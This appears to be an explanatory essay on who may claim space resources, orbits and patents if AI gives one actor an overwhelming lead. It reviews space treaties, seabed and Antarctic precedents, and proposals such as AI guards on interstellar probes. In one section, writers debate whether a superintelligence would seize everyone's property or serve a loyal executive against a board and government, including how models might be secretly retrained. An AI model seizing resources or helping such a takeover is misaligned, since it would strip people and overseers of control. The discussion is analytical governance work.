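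If a company's AI system conceived an invention alone, nobody can validly patent it in the United States. The company could keep the invention secret, or publish it and let anyone use it. It might also be tempted to name an employee as the inventor. The patent office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors, so a false claim might come to light only if someone challenged the patent in court.

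The human-inventor rule is therefore a weak limit on a first mover that wants to file for patents on a huge scale. Fagan imagines a company whose AI system searches a patent database for gaps between existing inventions and suggests new inventions to link them. Employees review the suggestions and lawfully file for patents, and the system then sells licences to the businesses on either side of each gap. A company that did this across a whole industry could charge its competitors for combining things they had already invented.

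In 1991 and 1992 the US National Institutes of Health applied for patents on more than 2,700 fragments of human genes, which its researchers had sequenced with automated machines. Nobody knew what most of the genes did. The Supreme Court had held in 1966 that an inventor must show a specific use, because a patent "is not a hunting license". The patent office rejected the applications, and the institutes dropped them in 1994.

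The court set another limit in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen had described 26 antibodies that lower cholesterol but claimed every antibody that worked the same way. The judges unanimously rejected the claim because a patent must teach others how to make everything it covers. Both rules would stop a company from patenting millions of molecules just by listing them. They would be less effective against a company whose AI system could also work out what each molecule was good for and how to make it.

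Fees would not stop a rich company either. Under the US fees set in 2025, a large company pays about $3,300 to apply for a patent and have it issued, and about $14,500 more to keep it in force for the full term. A million patents would cost about $3.3 billion to get and another $14.5 billion to keep. The patent office receives roughly 600,000 applications a year, so a million more would delay everyone else's.

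The legal scholar Ryan Abbott proposes a different remedy in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019). Nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field, and Abbott argues that examiners should assume this person uses AI, which would make many more inventions count as obvious. This would work well against a company whose AI was only slightly better than everyone else's, but less well against one that was years ahead, because its inventions would not be obvious to anyone using ordinary tools.

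### Which conditions prevent hoarding

Use requirements work best when the holder's claim shrinks to match what it has built, as the ITU's rules have required since 2019. Many countries apply a similar idea to patents, and can let others use an invention if its owner hasn't used it within about three years of getting the patent. The United States has no general rule of this kind. Like Locke's limit on waste, however, a use requirement would not restrain a first mover that could use everything it claimed.

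An expiry date ends a claim even if the owner is using all of it. A patent lasts about twenty years from filing, and after that anyone can use the invention. Satellite operators, however, can usually renew their rights and replace their satellites, so a good orbital position may never become free. A fixed term would help latecomers more, as long as the holder could not count on renewal.

A yearly fee for each satellite an operator has claimed but not launched could discourage speculation. At $1,000 per satellite, China would owe about $242 million a year for its filings and SpaceX $1 billion for Starmind, while a small country planning 50 satellites would owe $50,000. The fee would probably get rid of many paper satellites. But a company that can spend $17 billion on spectrum could afford it, and would owe nothing once its satellites were in orbit. To restrain such a company, the fee would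 also have to cover satellites in use and rise steeply with the company's total holdings.

Of these conditions, only reserved shares still work when one actor could put everything to good use, because that actor cannot claim the reserved part however fast it builds. Reserved places can sit unused, as the idle geostationary positions show, but a holder could avoid this by renting its place to the first mover for a fixed period and taking it back when ready to use it, much as Tonga rented out orbital positions for which it had no satellites of its own.

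## Does space law already forbid the claims?

No treaty reserves part of the Moon or the asteroids for latecomers. The main legal limit on a first mover there is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has more than 110 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The treaty forbids national appropriation but does not define the term, and lawyers disagree about whether mining counts.

### What the treaty requires

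Article I of the Outer Space Treaty lets every state explore and use outer space on an equal footing, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. It also requires them to do so for the benefit of all countries. When the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the treaty in 1967, it recorded its understanding that the United States could decide for itself how to share the benefits of its space activities. On that reading, the article does not oblige the United States to share profits.

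Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other ...". A state therefore cannot gain title to land on the Moon through effective occupation, even if it keeps many robots there.

Article VI makes each state responsible for what its agencies and companies do in space. The "appropriate State" must authorise a company's activities and keep supervising them. But a company may have its headquarters in one country, a subsidiary in another and a launch site in a third, and the treaty does not specify which of them is the appropriate state. A first mover might be able to choose the government with the least demanding requirements.

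Under Article IX, states must show "due regard" for one another's interests. A state must consult others before going ahead if it expects its own or its companies' activities to interfere harmfully with theirs. Other states can request consultations but cannot veto the project. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that the institutions governments built for space during the Cold War no longer work effectively.

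Article II mentions only national appropriation, but nearly everyone now accepts that the ban covers individuals too, as Lowe notes in Reason. A private title would be worth little unless a government upheld it, and a government that did so would in effect be appropriating the land. Some people think individuals may claim land in space because the article doesn't mention them. Gregory Nemitz, an American, registered a claim to the asteroid Eros in 2000, and sent NASA a $20 parking bill after it landed a probe there the next year. He later sued, and a US court dismissed the case in 2004.

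### The case that miners own what they extract

On the more permissive reading, Article II stops anyone from owning a crater, but a company can own the ice it digs out. The treaty gives states the freedom to use space, and nobody can turn ice into drinking water or fuel without consuming it. Article II also doesn't mention resources. Supporters rely on a comparison with fishing on the high seas, where crews own the fish they catch even though nobody owns the sea.

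Jinyuan Su, an international lawyer at Wuhan University, argues that the ban is meant to prevent conflicts over competing territorial claims, and that a company selling ice makes no such claim. Su also sees a clear trend among states towards treating extraction as part of the freedom to use space, but would prohibit claims to own resources still in the ground.

The oldest state practice on owning space resources concerns Moon rocks. Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms and Soviet probes about 300 grams, and other states did not object when the two governments kept them. In 1993 Sotheby's sold three specks of Soviet lunar soil for $442,500. In 2003 a US court treated a Moon rock as stolen property belonging to Honduras, which had received it as a gift from the United States.

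### The case that large-scale mining is appropriation

Supporters of the stricter reading reply that Article II forbids appropriation by means of use, so the freedom to use space cannot include every use that takes something permanently. A state that licenses a company to remove all the ice from a crater gives the company most of what makes the crater worth owning. Article VI makes the state responsible for the company, so it cannot dismiss the mining as a private matter.

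The negotiating record gives this reading some support. In 1966 Belgium's delegate noted that several delegations had interpreted non-appropriation as ruling out private property titles as well as sovereignty, and that apparently no one had disputed this. But a ban on private titles to lunar land would satisfy that interpretation without settling who owns ice that a company has already dug up.

The Moon rocks may be a weak precedent for mining. Astronauts collected them for research, which Article I protects separately, and a mine would produce far more than the 382 kilograms they brought back. Aganaba, in *Deriving Meaning Through Treaty Interpretation*, asks whether the law should distinguish between using local resources to support exploration and exploiting them commercially. If so, a base that used local ice for its own drinking water would have a stronger case than one that sold the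 ice.

Either side can use the comparison with the sea. Fish stocks can replenish themselves but ice in a crater can't, so minerals on the deep seabed are a closer match. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids its parties to mine those minerals without permission from an international authority. But states had to negotiate that rule, which suggests that the freedom of the seas did not clearly forbid seabed mining before.

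*Is Space the New Wild West of the 21st Century* (2024) traces the dispute to ambiguity in space law's founding texts. The permissive reading seems better for small quantities, because states have accepted private and public ownership of lunar material for decades, but that acceptance is much weaker evidence that the law allows a mine that empties a crater.

### National laws and the Artemis Accords

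The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have written the permissive reading into national law. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets citizens own and sell the resources they obtain, subject to the country's international obligations. Congress added that it was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body.

The act does not define "obtained", and Durrani concludes that international law does not resolve the ambiguity. If a company can obtain ice only by digging it up, it owns only the ice it has extracted. If finding or fencing off a deposit is enough, the act would let the company own the whole deposit, which is close to owning land.

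Luxembourg's 2017 law declares that people can own space resources, and it offers licences to companies with a registered office there, including subsidiaries of foreign firms. The United Arab Emirates' 2019 law also provides for licensed mining. Under Japan's 2021 law, a company that extracts resources under an approved plan owns them once it takes possession of them with the intent to own them.

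NASA has tried to create practice to go with these laws. In 2020 it agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, at prices from $1 to $15,000, to set a precedent for companies to own and sell lunar material. *Space Mining*, by Byers and Boley, discusses these purchases. One of the sellers, Japan's ispace, received the first licence under the Japanese law in 2022, but its lander crashed the next year.

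Common Wealth argues that wealthy countries and companies are trying to rewrite international law to privatise space. But a national law cannot change other countries' treaty rights, and is mainly evidence of how one government interprets them.

The Artemis Accords have much wider support. The United States and seven partners launched these non-binding principles for space exploration in 2020, and Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026, according to Shaw (2026), in *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*. China and Russia have not signed. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The word "inherently" leaves room for some extraction to be appropriation.

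Governments that sign the Accords can still hold different views on who should benefit. Mexico has signed them but also belongs to the Moon Agreement. In 2025, its delegate told the UN's legal subcommittee on space that all activities must respect shared benefit and non-appropriation, according to the UN's *Outer Space* transcript of that session.

The Accords also provide for safety zones, which are areas around an operation where normal work or an accident could cause harmful interference. A state announces the zone, and other signatories agree to coordinate with that state before working there. The state should keep the zone to a reasonable size, adjust it as the work changes and end it when the operation ends. Signatories also promise to respect free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

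Supporters see the zones as a practical way to carry out Article IX. If two landers could damage each other, the second crew needs to know where the first lander is. The danger is that a state could treat a request to coordinate as a right to refuse entry and keep others out for as long as it liked.

### Why few states joined the Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of 1979 restricts ownership much more clearly. It makes the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, and applies the same rules to other bodies in the solar system. No state, company or person may own the surface, the subsurface or natural resources "in place". Parties must set up an international regime once exploitation is about to become feasible. They must also share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that contributed to exploration.

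Even this does not fully settle who owns extracted ice. Supporters of mining argue that "in place" implies a company may own the ice once it has removed it. The parties could decide otherwise when they design the regime, but they have not designed one.

The Moon Agreement has only 17 parties, and none is a major space power, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Equity in the Space Frontier*. Joining meant accepting a future regime without knowing its terms. American opponents feared the regime would resemble the seabed rules then being negotiated, and the L-5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in space, lobbied against the agreement. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed. Without them, countries that had no rockets would have gained little by joining. Saudi Arabia joined, but signed the Artemis Accords in 2022 and left the agreement in January 2024.

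### What the UN working group has agreed

A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is trying to find principles that both camps can accept. It began work in 2022 with a five-year mandate. Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024) described a "grand bargain" that would support private companies while protecting essential public policies as still possible.

Member states received COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* in March 2025. That July, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, separated ideas that members seemed broadly to agree on from those they did not. Under the less disputed principles, miners would have to preserve free access to all areas and restore their sites as far as practicable. States would also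 have to consider the interests of countries that cannot mine yet but may want to later.

Members did not agree on a clause, almost identical to the one in the Accords, stating that extraction is not inherently appropriation. They were also divided over temporary safety zones and whether miners must avoid exhausting a site or destroying a celestial body. They could accept that mining must not amount to appropriation, but they could not accept a statement of when it does. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that the clause on extraction was still in dispute that October.

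In April 2026 Freeland said that the group would circulate a consolidated draft by early September and meet as many as six more times, starting on 24 September. The group hopes to reach consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space* transcript of the April session.

Consensus lets any member block the result, and members of the parent committee have struggled to agree on much smaller matters. The Secure World Foundation reports that in February 2026 the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in favor of "countries in special situations". China and several others insisted on keeping the old term, and no alternative won consensus at the committee's next full session. Even if the mining principles pass, they will only be recommendations.

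### Four cases

The two readings differ least over a small amount of ore and most over an asteroid that a company consumes completely.

| Case | If miners own what they extract | If large licensed extraction can be appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| A tonne of ore | Lawful | Probably lawful, especially for research or use on site |
| A long-lasting safety zone around a factory | Doubtful if it limits free access | Unlawful once it keeps others out in practice |
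| An asteroid consumed whole | Each tonne is lawful, but the total is in doubt | Unlawful without international agreement |
| A swarm of solar collectors | Mostly lawful, as a use of open space | Unlawful if it leaves others unable to use the Sun's light |

The permissive reading helps the factory's owner less than it helps the miner, because it gives rights over products, not places. Suppose a company draws a safety zone with a radius of two kilometres, the distance NASA recommends between a new lander and existing equipment. The zone would cover about 12.6 square kilometres, and eighteen of them would cover about as much area as one of NASA's candidate landing areas at the lunar south pole. The company could defend each zone on safety grounds, and its promise to end the zones when work stops would mean little if robots kept the factories running for a century.

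The asteroid is a harder case for the permissive reading. NASA has collected about 122 grams of material from Bennu, which is roughly 500 metres wide and has a mass of about 73 million tonnes. If a company's machines removed 1,000 tonnes in their first year and doubled their output every year, they would finish Bennu early in the seventeenth year, removing the last tenth in about six weeks. The company would own each tonne as it dug it up and would never claim to own the asteroid, but it would leave none of it for anyone else to use.

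A fishing crew takes its catch and leaves the sea behind, so it makes sense to distinguish owning the fish from owning the water. That distinction is harder to apply to the asteroid Bennu, because a miner could extract all of it. Some lawyers avoid the problem by arguing that a rock small enough to move is not a "celestial body", a term the Outer Space Treaty leaves undefined. On that view, a company could own Bennu outright, and it could claim larger asteroids as its machines became more powerful.

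A solar swarm requires hardly any extraction beyond the material to build it. Article VIII of the treaty protects the owner's rights in objects launched into space, and satellites have held positions in orbit for decades without most states calling that appropriation. Tentative wording in Freeland and Ahmed's draft would exclude solar energy from the definition of "space resources". The new principles would then not cover the largest energy source in the solar system, although the treaty would still apply.

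A latecomer could argue that a swarm of collectors that captured nearly all the Sun's light would deny other states their equal freedom to use space, and would effectively occupy the region around the Sun. That seems a reasonable interpretation of Articles I and II. But the first thousand collectors would be as lawful as any other satellites, and states have not agreed how many would be too many.

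Distinguishing a place from the resources extracted from it works well when people take a little and leave the rest usable. At the scale AI might allow, the law would also need a threshold, such as a share of a crater, an asteroid or the Sun's output, above which extraction counts as appropriation, and neither reading provides one.

### Whether to outlaw large grabs now

MacAskill would like governments to settle this before anyone can take so much. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared a world where international law clearly lets anyone grab space resources with one where it clearly treats doing so as stealing from others. He thinks the difference could determine whether a leading country goes ahead. If the law clearly prohibited it, the country's voters might not want to break an agreement, and other countries could more credibly threaten to intervene.

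MacAskill also thinks governments have a selfish reason to agree now, because none can be sure it will be ahead later. He accepts that the law may turn out to be irrelevant, but without a clear rule, a leader's rivals might have no recognised wrong to object to.

An essay for Forethought suggests some smaller steps. States could choose rules for today's modest uses that would still work at a much larger scale. They could add a clause to new space laws requiring international agreement for claims beyond the solar system. Stricter limits could also take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

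Supporters of permissive rules reply that mining companies need certainty much sooner. A lender will not finance a mine if an international body might later declare its ice stolen. A strict rule could also discourage law-abiding companies and leave the resources to someone willing to ignore it. These are good reasons to guarantee that early miners own what they extract.

They are weaker reasons to allow unlimited claims. A base that uses 100 tonnes of water a year would need 3,000 tonnes over thirty years. A rule could guarantee a company's title to a million tonnes and still forbid it to consume all of Bennu. The limit would remove some of the hope of enormous profits, which may help attract investors, and companies might try to avoid it by dividing their holdings among subsidiaries. But most early mines would never come near the limit.

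### What would settle the disagreement

A judgment from the International Court of Justice would carry great weight, but the court can decide disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China and Russia have none in force. The UN General Assembly could instead ask for an advisory opinion, as it did about Western Sahara. The opinion would not be binding, but it would make it harder for a government to say that the law was unclear. The question would have to mention scale, because judges asked only about mining in general might settle whether a tonne of ore can be claimed but not whether a whole asteroid can.

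States could also settle the question by treaty. It might be enough to add one sentence, such as "A state appropriates a celestial body if it or its companies take more than an agreed share without the other parties' consent." An amendment to the Outer Space Treaty binds only the states that accept it, so this would achieve little unless the United States and China accepted it.

State practice could settle the matter more slowly. Under treaty law, judges take account of later practice that shows the parties agree on a treaty's meaning. If a company sold thousands of tonnes of lunar ice and no government protested, its right to sell the ice would become hard to dispute. A Chinese law like Japan's would be especially strong evidence of that agreement, because China has not joined the Accords.

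Protests can prevent that kind of agreement from forming. The Dutch Treaty Database records that when Colombia declared that a treaty did not contradict rights it claimed, Germany formally objected that the declaration could not change Colombia's obligations under Article II. States that accept small mines but oppose large claims could put both positions in writing when the first ice goes on sale. If they wait until a company has taken half an asteroid, the company will be able to cite their years of silence as evidence that they agreed.

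## Could any limit hold against an actor far ahead?

A cap on lunar claims or a reserved share for latecomers achieves little if nobody can enforce it against the strongest party. Some people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) think nobody will be able to. Yet powerful states have several times accepted limits on resources they might have taken.

### Whether property rights would survive superintelligence

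In *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen says it is a failure of imagination to expect, as some writers do, that shares in AI companies will make their holders rich enough to own galaxies. He argues that property rights are entries in government databases and last only while somebody powerful upholds them. The Spanish had better weapons than the Aztecs and took their gold. Lermen expects a superintelligence to be more powerful than any government, so he sees no reason why it would leave the universe to the people named in the database.

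He thinks the rights could also fail if the AI obeyed somebody. A chief executive with a superintelligence loyal only to him would not resign just because the board had the legal power to dismiss him. If there were many AIs, they might respect one another's property, much as states recognise one another's borders, without respecting humans' property. Even an AI that cared about everyone would have little reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over.

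In his reply, Scott Alexander accepts that nobody will own anything if AI systems turn against people. But he thinks they may keep following a written specification, as companies now try to train them to do. The specification would require them to serve users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. To change this secretly, a chief executive would need to replace the staff who align the models with people who were both loyal and extremely competent. They would then have to retrain every important model over several months without anyone alerting the government. Alexander compares this to a hospital head trying to get staff to poison patients he disliked, and asks how easy that would be. If such plots usually fail, today's companies and governments could survive the transition, along with money and property.

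Another participant answered that a whole company might more easily turn its AI against the rest of the world. This danger is more relevant to unowned resources. Hospital staff would refuse to poison patients because they know it is murder, but engineers could send robots to take the lunar pole, sincerely believing it was open to whoever got there first.

A third view is that AI systems would respect property if they owned some. Salib and Goldstein (2026) would let AIs own property, make contracts and go to court. They argue that without these rights, humans and AIs would each do best by disempowering the other, even if they lost a lot in the process. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that an owner who helps to rob others has to fear being robbed next. Lermen's point about AIs that recognise only one another's property is a serious objection. If Assadi is right, the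 same fear would protect a first mover's enormous holdings as well as everyone else's small ones.

If Lermen is right, neither a treaty on lunar ice nor a first mover's title to the ice will restrain a superintelligence. If Alexander is right, rules written now could matter more than laws usually do, because the AI systems running the mines would themselves be trained to obey the law. A clear ban on consuming a whole asteroid would then restrain them directly. In the Forethought essay that introduced "seizers keepers", MacAskill recommends requiring AI systems to follow the law and limiting even senior executives' access to them, mainly to protect against coups. The same measures could help enforce a limit on resources if the limit was clear. An AI system told to obey an ambiguous treaty might adopt the reading its owner's lawyers preferred.

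It also matters whom the AI obeys when its company and its government disagree. Alexander suggested in an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, that the White House could ask AI companies to put the government first, and he thought this would be an easy request to make now. That would help a government control a company that claimed too much, but it would not restrain the government.

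### Svalbard under Norwegian rule

Svalbard is a group of Arctic islands about halfway between Norway and the North Pole. Before 1920 no state governed it, and companies from several countries mined coal there and quarrelled over their claims. The Svalbard Treaty, signed in Paris that year, gave Norway full sovereignty but attached conditions. Citizens and companies of every country in the treaty may enter, fish, hunt and mine on the same terms as Norwegians. Norway can collect taxes there only to pay for running Svalbard, and cannot fortify the islands or use them for war. A Danish commissioner examined the older claims to land.

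The great powers gave up little by agreeing. Their companies kept their access, and a small neutral country was easier to accept as governor than a rival. Russia, then in a civil war, took no part in the negotiations. The Soviet government objected at first but recognised Norway's sovereignty in 1924 and joined the treaty in 1935.

The arrangement has lasted well. In 1944 the Soviet Union pressed Norway to scrap the treaty and share control of the islands, and Norway eventually refused. Throughout the Cold War, a Soviet company still mined coal there, on the territory of a NATO member. The main dispute today concerns resources the negotiators did not foresee. Norway holds that equal access ends at the edge of its territorial waters, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ruled against a Latvian company that wanted to catch snow crab farther out. A lunar agreement that listed only ice and landing sites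 could leave a similar gap.

Svalbard is a poor model for a first mover that wants to govern the lunar pole and promises to let others in. Norway was weaker than several of the states it had to let in, so breaking its promise would have been dangerous. A leader in AI would have much less to fear. Anyone copying the arrangement would therefore need a governor with no prospect of dominating the place, and would also have to find a way around the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation.

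### Frozen claims in Antarctica

By the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims, but each reserved the right to make one later.

Twelve states, including all of these, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. The treaty leaves ownership unsettled, but while it is in force, nothing a state does can strengthen or weaken anyone's claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. This reverses the doctrine of effective occupation, so a country that has run a base for sixty years has no better title than when it arrived.

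A similar clause for the Moon would take away one of the main reasons to race there. A company whose robots had worked a ridge for six years could not cite that work as evidence of a right to it. But the company would still be on the ridge, so the clause would need a companion rule about making room for others.

Each superpower wanted to stop the other from building military bases in Antarctica, and neither was giving up anything it could profitably use. The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases and weapons tests. It also lets its decision-making parties send observers to any station at any time, so nobody has to rely on promises. States with territorial claims could tell their voters they had surrendered nothing.

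In 1988 the parties to the Antarctic Treaty agreed on a convention to regulate mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and it never took effect. The parties instead banned mining in a 1991 protocol, which came into force in 1998. From 2048 any state with a vote can call a conference to review the protocol, but the ban stays until binding rules on mining replace it.

Nobody has mined in Antarctica, but the ban on mining there may not be the reason. The ice is kilometres thick in places, the seas are dangerous, and the same minerals are cheaper to dig up elsewhere. Robots that could mine there at a profit would be the first real test of the ban.

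### Two sites on the seabed

Parts of the deep ocean floor hold nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) made seabed minerals beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to manage them.

A company that wants to mine nodules needs a state to sponsor it. Unless it applies for a site already set aside, it must offer the Authority an area big enough for two mines, divided into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority chooses one part and reserves it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own planned mining company. Since the applicant cannot know which part it will get, it has a good reason to divide the area fairly.

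This rule deals well with an applicant that is far ahead, because exploring faster also creates more reserved sites. But the Authority bases its choice on data the applicant supplies, and a company with much better AI might see value in one half that nobody else could detect. A reserved site is also of little direct use to a country that cannot mine. Nauru and Tonga have sponsored two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, to explore reserved sites. The two countries can earn money from this, as Tonga did from its orbital positions, but the expertise stays with the company.

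President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention. His government objected to its limits on production, its duty to transfer technology and the lack of guaranteed American influence. A second agreement in 1994 dropped the production limits and the duty to transfer technology, and offered the United States a permanent seat on the Authority's council. Most other industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate has never voted on the convention. The United States could stay out partly because it already had most of what it wanted. It treats the convention's navigation rules as customary law, which it can rely on without joining.

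In April 2025 the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14285* directed officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, under a 1980 US law that Congress had passed as a stopgap until a treaty came into force. The order cites the need for secure mineral supplies and China's growing influence over the seabed. It also requests a report on whether an international system for sharing the benefits is feasible, so it does not reject sharing altogether.

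The Metals Company then announced that it would seek permission to mine through its American subsidiary. The Authority's council asked for an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The company's two subsidiaries with international contracts, NORI and TOML, sued the Authority, in the first such cases before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. The chamber issued provisional orders on 18 July 2026 but has not settled the dispute, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). That month the Authority extended NORI's exploration contract, as PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reported. The company therefore still has an exploration contract under the international system while it seeks American permission to mine outside that system.

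A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals, passed an early stage of the American process in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). In September, campaigners sued over the government's certification of The Metals Company's exploration application, arguing that officials had kept the relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The Metals Company expects a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

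The Authority has 171 member states plus the European Union, but has not finished its rules for commercial mining. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) predicts that the talks will continue into 2027. More than 40 governments oppose mining in international waters for now, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). They have good environmental reasons to wait, but companies that want to mine can say that the international process will not get them permission.

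Nobody mined outside the seabed regime for decades, but commercial mining was impractical for most of that time. Now that a company thinks it can make money, the most powerful country is preparing to license it unilaterally. The convention bars its members from recognising such claims, so ports, smelters and buyers in those countries may refuse the metal. Their response will be better evidence of the limit's strength than the years when nobody wanted to break it.

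### Intelsat's temporary terms

The United States had a large lead in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a global network alone. Instead, in 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the members jointly owned the satellites and voted in proportion to their use of the system.

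The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. Important decisions also needed another 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European member had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply the votes together, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. The United States still needed other members' votes for every important decision.

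The other members accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The United States had promised to renegotiate, and talks began in 1969. Under the new agreements, which took effect in 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40 per cent of the vote, however much it used the system. The American company that had managed the network also had to hand over control.

The United States shared Intelsat with other countries because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system on them would have defeated the purpose. It also needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but realised they lacked the technology. Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969. It later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and the United States had less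 reason to support it after the Cold War. Its members privatised it in 2001.

MacAskill recommends that laws and institutions for space expire after a period such as 20 years unless governments renew them. That would help people correct early mistakes. Renegotiating Intelsat reduced the leader's power, but a leader in AI might enter renegotiation much stronger than before. If a limit on its claims expired automatically, it could escape the limit by waiting. It would be safer to let permission to use a resource expire but have limits stay in force until the parties agree on new ones, as the Antarctic mining ban does.

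### Whether 80 per cent beats an 80 per cent chance

MacAskill also argues that sharing would serve the leader's own interests. He writes that the United States should prefer 80 per cent of a very large pie to an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. Whether that is right depends on how much the leader values the last 20 per cent.

Suppose the leader can accept a deal for 80 per cent of the resources or gamble on an 80 per cent chance of getting them all, and that the whole amount is worth 1. If twice as much is always twice as good, both options are worth 0.8, and the leader has no reason to prefer either. But if value rises with the square root of the amount, four times as much is only twice as good. The deal is then worth √0.8, or about 0.89, while the gamble is still worth 0.80, so the leader should take the deal.

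A deal can also be better than conflict because fighting destroys some of the resources. If the leader wins with probability *p* and the fight destroys a fraction *c* of the resources, the smallest certain share it should accept is *p*(1 − *c*) when value is proportional to the amount held, and *p*²(1 − *c*) when value is proportional to the square root of that amount.

| Leader's chance of winning | Proportional value, free conflict | Proportional value, conflict destroys 10% | Square-root value, free conflict | Square-root value, conflict destroys 10% |
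|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| 99% | 99% | 89% | 98% | 88% |

If a leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight for all the resources, and the value it places on them grows with the square root of its share, it should give up as much as 36 per cent to avoid the fight. At 99 per cent it should give up only 2 per cent. The expected losses from conflict are then a stronger reason to share than diminishing returns, but a leader that far ahead may also expect to win with few losses. The argument for sharing is therefore strongest while the outcome is uncertain, and weakens as the leader pulls ahead, which is when other countries need it most.

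With square-root values, the size of the prize doesn't affect what share the leader should accept, but it does if value grows more slowly still. Suppose each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, and the prize is a billion times what the leader has now, which is about 30 doublings. If losing would leave the leader where it is today, an 80 per cent chance of the prize is worth 24 certain doublings. One sixty-fourth of the prize would provide those, so the leader should accept a guaranteed share of less than 2 per cent rather than gamble.

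Someone who wants a comfortable life for a group of people would probably be satisfied with a limited share, since even a tiny part of the Sun's output would support it. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may value the last galaxy as much as the first. A government that cares mainly about being stronger than its rivals is harder still to satisfy, because it sees even the 20 per cent left to them as a threat. Rivals would also need some assurance that the leader would not take their share later.

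### An AI guard on every interstellar probe

That assurance is hardest to give across interstellar distances. If settlers in one galaxy seized another, their neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and punishing the settlers would take millions more. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) concludes that enforcement has to travel with the settlers. The idea comes from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the name comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which is limited to protecting people and their property and enforcing contracts.

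Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a narrow code. The code would forbid settlers from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that could destroy the universe. Some physicists think such destruction might be possible, by setting off a change in the vacuum that would spread at the speed of light. The AI would remain powerful enough to defeat anyone in the colony, and would monitor industry and new AI systems to keep that advantage. It would stop any new probe that didn't carry a copy of the AI or that broke the rules against wasteful racing. Settlers would govern themselves in other matters.

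The AI could also make long-distance agreements enforceable. Without it, people in two galaxies who promised to use some of their resources for each other's purposes could not check that the other side was keeping its word. The proposal leaves open whether the AI should collect taxes for public goods. Legitimate authorities could send updates to the code, for example after a vote or the discovery of a new danger.

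The paper lists several drawbacks. A bad code might last forever if it were hard to change, while a code that was easy to change would invite people to corrupt it. If every colony used the same design, one flaw could affect them all at once. Using several designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. The plan would also require extensive surveillance, which some people would see as incompatible with freedom or privacy. The authors would not trust any present government with such power, and say they would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code.

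They suggest that the guards could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the settled galaxies too far apart to affect one another. That would end the surveillance but leave nobody to prevent extreme suffering afterwards.

A guard that protects property also needs to know who owns what. If one company had already claimed most of the reachable galaxies, the guards would protect its claim against everyone else, which would make "seizers keepers" permanent. The company might even pay for the guards. The proposal could preserve a fair allocation, but people would have to agree on one before the first launch and have a way to stop the leader from launching until then.

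### What makes a limit hold

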